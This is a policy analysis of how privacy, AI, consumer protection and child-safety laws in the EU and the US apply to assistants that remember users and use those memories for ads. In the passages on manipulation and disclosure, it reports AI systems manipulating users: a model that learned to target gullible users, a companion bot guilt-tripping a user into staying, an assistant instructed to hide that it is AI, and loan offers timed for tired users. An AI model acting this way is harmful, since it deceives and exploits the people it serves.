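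Other organizations can also use a record to make decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank relies on heavily. By the same logic, Article 22 could apply to an AI company that sold lenders a financial reliability score based on people's chats. None of the companies discussed here has announced such a product.

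### The ruling on sensitive inferences

In August 2022, the Court of Justice decided a Lithuanian case in which the head of an organization that received public money had refused to file a declaration of his private interests. Lithuanian law required him to name his spouse or partner in the declaration, which the ethics commission would have published online. A partner's name isn't on the GDPR's list of special category data, but the court held that publishing it counted as processing such data because readers can often infer a person's sexual orientation from it.

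This matters for assistants because they hold so much material from which someone could infer an illness or a belief. If the woman had instead asked about panic attacks, therapists and sick leave, without ever mentioning antidepressants, those questions together could amount to health data. The rule applied to the ethics commission even though it had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, so a company can't escape the rule simply by saying it never meant to draw the inference.

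It is hard to decide which inferences should count. A request for recipes without pork might reveal a person's religion, or just a dislike of pork. If every possible inference counted, companies would have to treat nearly everything people type as sensitive, and the special protection would lose much of its meaning. The court didn't say how likely an inference has to be to count. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it ruled that orders for medicines are health data even though the customer might be buying them for someone else, which suggests a fairly low threshold.

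### The ruling on personalized ads

The Court of Justice's leading judgment on ads began as a competition case. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining people's Facebook activity with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent. Meta sued, and the court ruled on July 4, 2023. According to Sarzana's *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione* (2026), Italy's highest court was still relying on the judgment three years later.

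Meta argued that personalization was part of its contract with users. The court replied that data is necessary for a contract only if the company can't provide the main service without it, and it doubted that even a personalized feed met this test. Meta also claimed a legitimate interest in financing a free service with ads. The court accepted that this interest exists but held that users can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalized ads without asking them. The remaining legal basis was consent, which a dominant company can validly obtain only if users are free to refuse each use of data that the service doesn't need and still have access to an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

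Under the judgment, a company almost certainly needs the woman's consent before it uses her entry to choose ads. Facebook users know that an advertising company runs the site, and someone who asks whether she can drink wine with her medication has even less reason than they do to expect an ad based on what she wrote. Her consent to memory isn't enough, because she must be able to refuse the ads and keep the memory. In October 2026, Google described an arrangement in which connecting Gmail for better answers also allows Search to use inferences from Gmail for ads. If Google offered this arrangement to Europeans, it would probably have to ask about the ads separately.

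The court also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole collection. The woman's entry, for example, mentions her fear of failure and her medication in the same sentence. A company that wanted to use only her fear of failure for ads would first have to separate it from the medication.

Consent doesn't allow unlimited use of personal data. In October 2024, in a case brought by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Meta may not use all the data it has on someone for ads without limits on the data's age or type. So even if a user agrees to personalized ads, the company can't keep using everything the user ever told it for them.

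### Friends and colleagues who never agreed

The woman has also told her assistant that her manager is getting divorced and that her friend Ana has bipolar disorder. The GDPR exempts what people do with data in their private lives, so she can discuss both with an assistant, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that stores what she wrote.

The provider has neither a contract with the woman's manager nor the manager's consent, so it has to rely on a legitimate interest. That may be enough if it uses the information only to help the woman write a tactful email. That basis is much less convincing if an agent builds a page on the manager from other people's emails, as Meta's Muse does in the United States.

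Ana's illness is a harder case, because legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions for special category data. Taken literally, the law would require the company to get Ana's explicit consent before storing a sentence her friend typed in a private chat. The Lithuanian ruling supports this strict reading, since a partner's name can reveal the partner's sexual orientation as well as that of the person who filed the declaration. But an assistant could fully comply only by refusing to remember most of what people say about those close to them. A workable compromise would be to use such facts within the chat but never store them as memories or use them for ads.

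The company is also supposed to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, usually within a month. It doesn't have to if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it probably has no address for Ana. She has the right to ask whether it has data about her, but that right is close to useless in this situation. To answer, the company would have to search other people's chats for an Ana who might be her. If it found the right one, it would have to tell her what her friend had said in confidence.

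Regulators have protected non-users in simpler cases. In 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million after finding, among other things, that the company had not properly informed people who didn't use the app but whose phone numbers were in users' contact lists. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

### Why ad settings differ between Europe and the United States

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without using memories to select them, while in the United States memories could influence which ads users saw from the start. The 2023 judgment would explain this difference well, and so would an April 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The board doubted that large platforms could give people only a choice between paying and accepting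 personalized ads. It recommended a third, free option with ads that use less personal data, and OpenAI now offers roughly this in Europe. No comparable rule in the United States requires a company to ask users first.

This is an inference from where the settings differ, not OpenAI's own explanation, and the company may just have wanted to launch the simpler product first. Switzerland isn't bound by the GDPR, so OpenAI must have included it in the European group for some other reason, perhaps convenience. The United Kingdom has kept the text of the GDPR in its own law, yet OpenAI lists no exception for it. That fits the theory only if OpenAI gives more weight to the court's 2023 judgment, which doesn't bind British courts, than to the text. Still, Meta and OpenAI have both treated much the same places differently, which probably isn't a coincidence. Meta left out the EU and the UK when it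 began using AI chats for ads, and OpenAI left memory of past chats off for free users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK until they turned it on.

Even an ad based only on the current topic uses personal data, because the question comes from an identifiable user. If she asks about car insurance and mentions her antidepressants in the same message, the company needs to keep the mention of antidepressants out of the ad system. OpenAI's rule against ads beside conversations about health reduces the risk of a leak if its software recognizes the topic.

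### Fines, and what became of them

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the best-known case against an AI company ended without a fine.

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily blocked the service in Italy. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists further charges, including that OpenAI had failed to report the leak and to check users' ages. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate".

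A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had raised ten objections, but the court ruled only on the first, which concerned jurisdiction, so the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI of the charges. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the events but set one up in Ireland in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, says the court's reasoning, published on May 28, reveals a structural weakness in European enforcement, because a company can launch a product, attract an investigation, and then move the case to another regulator by opening an office. The rule still has a legitimate purpose, since without it a company could face more than two dozen separate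 proceedings over the same conduct.

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to check their ages. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) overlooks this fine when it sums up the enforcement record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante also fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026 for informing users poorly, protecting minors inadequately, and being late in assessing the risks and appointing a representative in the EU.

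Companies without an EU office, such as Luka, can't use the one-stop shop, so any national authority can act against them. This may be why the Garante has had more success with smaller companies than with OpenAI. It is unclear whether the Garante has taken the OpenAI case to Italy's highest court or whether Luka has challenged its fine.

The one-stop shop also doesn't cover the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that protects communications and the information on people's devices. In autumn 2026, Italy's Garante used this law to fine Meta €805 million, although Meta's EU headquarters are in Ireland. Panetta, in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, calls it the largest fine in the authority's history. The case concerned Facebook rather than an assistant, but the same law requires consent for most tracking code on websites, so it is relevant to tools like OpenAI's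 Pixel, which reports what people do after they see an ad.

None of the three Italian chatbot decisions dealt with stored memory. The events in the OpenAI case happened before ChatGPT had a memory feature. Companies therefore have little guidance from regulators on whether an entry like the woman's is legal.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the GDPR and several other laws. It needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote. The Council agreed on its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two negotiate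 a final text. A related law that simplifies the EU's AI rules has passed, but the changes to the GDPR were still proposals in early December 2026.

The governments have rejected or softened several of the Commission's ideas. The table combines their October position with the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a more detailed draft from May whose wording may have changed since.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council, 2026 |
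|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Data isn't personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person | Keeps the current definition (October) |
| Training AI on personal data | Can be a legitimate interest | Can be a legitimate interest, with a right to object (October) |
| Sensitive data that ends up in an AI system by accident | Allowed under safeguards | Allowed under safeguards, but not for what users type in prompts (May draft) |
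| Requests for a copy of one's data | Company can refuse if the person has a purpose other than data protection | Company can refuse if it shows that the person intends to abuse the right (May draft) |
| Automated decisions for a contract | Allowed even if a human could make the decision | The same (May draft) |

The proposed definition of personal data wouldn't have affected the woman's assistant, because its maker knows whose account the entry belongs to. But if the maker passed the entry to an advertising partner under a code number, the partner might no longer have had to follow the GDPR. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warned that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

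The rule on training would change less than it seems, because the European Data Protection Board already accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can justify training AI on personal data in some cases. Writing this into law would make it harder to challenge. The company could then train on the woman's fear of failure unless she objected, but under the May draft it couldn't use the new exception to keep her remark about antidepressants. Neither change would let a company use memories for personalized ads without consent, since advertising is a separate purpose.

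The rule on requests for data also affects researchers and employees. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory only because volunteers requested their files and donated them. Donating files for research is arguably a purpose other than protecting one's own data, so the Commission's wording might have let a company refuse. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a similar concern about employees. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, and a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection. The Council's version is safer for both groups because a company would have to demonstrate bad intent before refusing a request.

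In March 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the Council's first changes but still called for the rejection of the whole package. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*, so the final text could still differ considerably from the Council's.

### California

If the woman lived in Sacramento, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) would apply. It covers businesses above a certain size and generally lets them collect and use personal information until someone tells them to stop, whereas the GDPR requires them to have a legal basis from the start.

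California law is unusually clear that a conclusion about someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes is personal information if a business uses it to build a profile. An inference such as "fears failure in career decisions" fits closely. The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business produced them itself. They can also have them corrected.

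The right to deletion is weaker. Californians can have a business delete information that it collected "from the consumer". Read literally, this covers what the woman typed about her antidepressants but not what the software concluded about her fears. It also wouldn't help her manager, because the company got its information about the manager from her. The state has a platform for sending one deletion request to all registered data brokers, but an assistant that deals with its users directly isn't a data broker.

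Californians can also opt out of having their data sold or "shared", which means passing it on for ads based on their activity across different companies' services. ChatGPT ads based on ChatGPT's own memories don't fit this definition, because the data stays within the service she chose to use. Data that a shop sends to OpenAI about her purchases might fit it. She can also limit the use of her health information to what the service needs and a few other purposes. So she could stop the company from using information about her antidepressants to choose ads, but she would have to ask, while in Lyon the company would need her permission first.

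The law also lets businesses use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle the attorney general's claims, including that it had given advertisers the titles of articles people read. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis, so, as in the Lithuanian case, others could infer private information from data that looked harmless.

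California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Businesses must explain the technology, and in many cases let people opt out, when it replaces or largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. The rules expressly exclude advertising. An earlier draft covered some profiling for ads, but the state's privacy agency removed that provision. European law leaves open the possibility that showing relentless loan ads to someone in debt could count as a significant decision.

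The United States has no general federal privacy law, though Congress has considered several bills. Federal health privacy rules bind hospitals, doctors and insurers, but they generally don't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot about her antidepressants. About 20 states have broad privacy laws, which differ in how they treat this kind of information. Colorado, for example, requires consent before a company processes health data, while California allows it unless the person opts out. In states without such a law, users depend mostly on narrower rules and on what the company has promised.

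## What do AI laws and consumer protection laws add?

Suppose the woman in Lyon has agreed to let her assistant remember her and use what it knows for ads. The company may then legally know that she worries about money and tends to say yes late in the evening. Whether it may offer her an expensive loan at 11 PM depends mostly on other laws, on manipulation and unfair selling.

### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

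The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) concerns how a system influences people, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns whose weaknesses it exploits. Each ban applies only if a system meets all of several conditions, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must materially distort a person's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

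Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if the system uses no manipulative technique. The system must still distort the person's behavior, or aim to, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on both bans aren't binding, the law firm Freshfields notes, because the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. According to the guidelines, a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, for example because it learned them from human feedback. That would cover a model like the one that learned to single out gullible users in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. Temporary unemployment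 and heavy debt count as economic situations that a system might exploit. Loneliness doesn't count under Article 5(1)(b), because it can affect anyone, though exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a).

Both bans allow ordinary personalized ads. If the assistant knows that the woman runs and shows her a labeled ad for running shoes, it hides nothing, and she can still compare prices. At worst, she buys a pair she doesn't need. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, confirms that the ban doesn't cover personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' own preferences and controls.

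A nudge timed for when a user is tired is harder to judge. The woman can see the loan offer, but not that the assistant waited until 11 PM because she is less careful then. That is arguably a manipulative technique. Tiredness isn't one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), but her financial situation could be, if the system chose her because she was in debt. The guidelines give a similar example of an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble.

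The regulator would also have to show that the timing changed what people decided. If good timing tripled the number of people who accepted a loan, the regulator could see the increase in the company's records but couldn't tell which borrowers would otherwise have said no. The case could still succeed, because Article 5(1)(a) also covers groups. But the outcome would depend on the product, since the same timing would probably be illegal if used to sell a ruinous loan and legal if used to sell a $20 phone case.

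In the third case, a companion chatbot tells a distressed user that it exists only for him and begs him not to go. This guilt-tripping is more clearly manipulative than a well-timed offer, and if he has a serious mental illness, Article 5(1)(b) could apply too. But in the study of companion apps, such replies delayed people's departure by less than a minute, which is not significant harm. A regulator would have a much stronger case if the chatbot had kept him from seeking help, or if months of such replies had made him dependent on it. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot caused his decline, not just that he used it more as he got worse.

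Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat for the worst uses of a user model, but an assistant that wastes an hour of someone's time each week probably doesn't cause significant harm. A regulator could make the untested argument that small losses to a million people add up to significant harm to a group.

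### What the AI Act makes companies disclose

The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 50, companies must design assistants so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to Usercentrics' *EU AI Act*. Companies that violate Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

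Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the EU postponed a different part of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, will now apply from December 2, 2027.

If Meta kept the instruction that Muse must never call itself AI in voice mode, it would have to disclose that Muse is an AI some other way in Europe. But Article 50 doesn't require an assistant to reveal that a stored memory shaped its answer. It does require companies to tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data, which can include a voice, but it doesn't cover emotions inferred from what people type. The woman would therefore be entitled to a notice if the assistant detected anxiety in her voice, but not if it found it in her email.

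### Whether the Digital Services Act covers assistants

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has three rules that would limit how companies use what they know about people. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling with special category data, even with the user's consent. Article 28(2) bans ads based on profiling when a company is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

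All three rules apply only to online platforms, services that store people's content and distribute it to the public, such as Facebook. A private chat with an assistant doesn't fit that definition. If Meta began using AI chats to choose ads in Facebook's European feed, it would have to follow these rules. OpenAI probably doesn't have to follow them for ads in ChatGPT, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform.

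The designation also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors and to users' mental well-being by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must include its advertising system in this assessment and publish a searchable collection of the ads it has shown. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks, which could help answer questions about engagement that outsiders currently can't.

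It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because it is a system related to search. If the Commission disagrees, the risk assessment might cover the woman's search for car loans but not the hour of sympathetic conversation that followed. Other assistants, such as Claude and Copilot, don't have these extra duties unless the Commission designates them.

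### Unfair selling, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers every business that deals with consumers in the EU, so it applies to assistants of any size. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that lead people into purchasing decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. It also requires companies to disclose clearly which search results someone has paid for. An assistant that searched for loans and listed a sponsor's loan first without saying so would probably break this rule.

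The directive's rules on aggressive selling fit user models surprisingly well. One sign of an aggressive practice is that the seller knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. A shop assistant usually knows nothing about a customer's misfortunes, but an AI assistant may have a written record of the woman's job worries, which could be evidence against the company. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission said that authorities can judge a personalized practice by its effect on the person it was aimed at. This matters because an offer that most people would ignore may be hard to resist for someone whose weaknesses the company knows.

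On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every business with a website or app. This would close the gap the DSA leaves for assistants. Article 12 would similarly extend the bans on ads that use sensitive data or minors' profiles. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide revenue in some cross-border cases.

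Article 12 would bar companies from using the fact that the woman takes antidepressants to target ads, even with her consent. The ban would not cover her fear of losing her job, because that is not special category data. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the Commission left that ban out of the article. A regulator could still challenge a particular ad under the general rules against unfair practices.

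The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act is more explicit than the current directive that continuing to use a service is a consumer decision, so a company could break the law by manipulating people into staying even if they buy nothing. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this clarification, along with the recognition that people can become vulnerable through their circumstances, not just through age or disability. But it leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents act for them.

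Users would also be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Such a switch is easy to design for a feed, but it is less clear what it would turn off in an assistant that keeps offering another useful suggestion.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had not taken positions on the proposal by mid-November. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it becomes law, so it offers users no protection yet.

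### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies mainly on a provision that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits.

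The rule on deception lets the FTC enforce only the promises a company has made. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, or Meta used Muse conversations for ads while denying it, the FTC could sue. It can also act when a company applies a weaker promise to data it collected under a stronger one, as it did against the education company Gateway Learning in 2004.

The rule on unfairness could cover the loan offer at 11 PM. Like a European regulator, the FTC would have to prove substantial harm, but it wouldn't have to show that the company used a subliminal technique or exploited a particular kind of vulnerability. The company would reply that the woman could have said no. Whether she could reasonably have avoided the harm may depend on whether she could have known why the offer came when it did.

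The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first violation of this provision. It first has to obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated a 2012 order.

On September 11, 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, how they use personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm to children. These questions directly concern the conflict between engagement and users' interests, and only the companies can answer them. But the FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry doesn't by itself change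 any product.

States have similar consumer protection laws and enforce them separately. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### From safety warnings to limits on memory

The first state laws on companion chatbots mostly require warnings. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion to remind users at the start of a session and at least every three hours that it is not human, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The company also needs a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The law defines an AI companion partly by its use of information from earlier sessions to personalize conversations, but it doesn't restrict such memory.

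California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on notices and suicide. It also requires break reminders for users the company knows are minors and measures to keep sexual content away from them. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that companies must also report to regulators every year. People harmed by a violation can sue, which gives the law more force than a notice requirement alone. But a company can follow these rules and still use a complete record of a user's fears to keep them talking.

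New York went much further with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer minors chatbots with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, and each violation can cost up to $25,000. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists among these features flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, and engagement optimization that overrides safety guardrails. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me".

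The law also prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned this more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. A company can still store the information, but it can't use what a teenager said about a breakup on Monday to make a conversation on Tuesday feel more intimate.

This rule can make advice worse. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child.

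Adults may feel the effects too, because the restrictions apply to everyone whose age the company hasn't checked. If the woman lived in New York and refused an age check, her assistant might not be allowed to remember in October that she feared for her job in March. A company that wants to keep using memory therefore has a strong reason to check ages. The law's definition is broad enough that it might cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but this isn't settled.

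California also passed a law on children's use of chatbots, SB 1119, in September 2026. Levy reports that companies must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa writes that SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, while New York judges what the chatbot does. An auditor in California could examine how memory encourages a child to keep talking, without lawmakers having to decide in advance which memories are harmful. Another approach would be to delete the record. A California Assembly committee analyzed a bill that defines an "ephemeral mode", in which the company permanently deletes a chat within 48 hours.

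The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Under Article 14, chatbots accessible to minors could not by default reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. That exception should permit the peanut warning. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the more serious example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover model training, which can make a chatbot feel like a friend too.

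| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main protection | Effect on user models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Notices and suicide procedures for all users | None, although memory is part of the definition |
| California SB 243 | In force | Notices and suicide procedures, with extra rules for minors | None |
| California SB 1119 | Signed | Risk assessments and audits for children's safety | Indirect, if auditors examine memory |
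| New York S9051B | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors and users of unchecked age | Limits the use of older personal information |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Design rules for chatbots accessible to minors | No reuse of earlier chats by default, except for safety |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Rules against manipulative and addictive design | Bans ads that use sensitive data or minors' profiles |

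None of the American laws in the table limits what a company may do with the memories it stores about an adult whose age it has checked.

### Attempts to override state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that so many different rules would burden companies without protecting children well. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers parental controls, industry standards and narrow rules against documented harms.

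Differing state laws do burden companies, since a chatbot that complies with California's law could still violate New York's. A single national rule could replace them, but Congress would have to agree on one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law, and New York and California both passed new chatbot laws the following year.

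Under Trump's order, the proposed federal law should not override state rules on child safety. If Congress followed that advice, laws like S9051B might survive, but state limits on how companies use what assistants remember about adults could be blocked. Companies can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B's vague wording raises free speech concerns, according to Brinsa.

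### A duty of loyalty

Most of these laws prohibit particular designs or require proof of harm. Some legal scholars want a broader rule that would bar companies that hold people's data from using it against their interests.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case for this in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Patients tell doctors private things because they need help, and they usually can't check whether the doctor is using the information properly. The law therefore makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, people who must act with care and loyalty toward those who depend on them. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position because they know a great deal about their users and invite their trust. He would give them narrower duties than doctors have and still let them earn money from ads. In an example he and Jonathan Zittrain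 gave the same year, a map app would be barred from recommending a route as the best one just because it passes a pancake restaurant that paid the app.

The comparison fits assistants better than it fits the social networks of 2016. People ask an assistant for advice, and it answers like a professional. The woman described her job worries because she wanted help, as a patient does.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) develops the idea of a duty of loyalty that would prohibit companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The duty would cover only what people have exposed to the company, so it wouldn't make an assistant responsible for every part of someone's life. More specific rules, such as those on personalization and influencing people, would define what loyalty requires in practice.

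Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of most large American technology companies owe a duty to the company and its shareholders under Delaware law. If the company earns more by keeping users hooked, loyalty to users conflicts with loyalty to shareholders. Doctors don't normally have such a conflict built into their job. Khan and Pozen ask what people would think of a doctor who earned most of his income by helping others sell things to his patients. They also fear that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up the companies or restricting their business models.

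Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that shareholders are entitled only to profits a company can earn legally. Just as directors can't increase profits by illegally polluting a river, they couldn't do so by betraying users if the law required loyalty to them. This reply is convincing on the narrow legal point, especially if a statute states that the duty to users comes first.

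It is less convincing on incentives. An ad-funded company would still gain by deciding doubtful cases in its own favor, and outsiders would see few of those decisions. Khan and Pozen also identify a dilemma. If a duty of loyalty forbids personalized ads, many companies have to change how they earn money, which goes further than Balkin proposed. If it permits them, someone has to decide which ads are disloyal. Richards and Hartzog's specific rules address part of this problem, and lawmakers could also combine a duty of loyalty with limits on business models.

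The Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, shows how a legislature might draw the line. It would forbid a company from using someone's data to benefit itself to that person's detriment if the use would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The company could not use the woman's fear of unemployment to sell her a ruinous loan, and nobody would have to prove that it had manipulated her. The bill would probably still allow the company's assistant to sympathize with her for an hour, because she would lose only time.

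A stricter duty could cover the hour of sympathy, but a court would have to decide whether she would endorse it on reflection, and she might. Companies could respond by cutting short conversations that people need, or by asking users to consent to everything. A workable law would probably have to limit which rights users can sign away and still leave them a lot of freedom in how they spend their evenings.

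The duty is easier to apply to an agent that buys things. A human agent who buys a car for a client may not take a commission from the dealer without the client's informed consent, because the commission gives the agent a reason to choose the wrong car. Under the same rule, Meta would have to tell Muse's users about the fees it plans to collect from businesses and get the users' consent. Even then, Meta could not let a dealer's higher fee lead Muse to pick a more expensive car.
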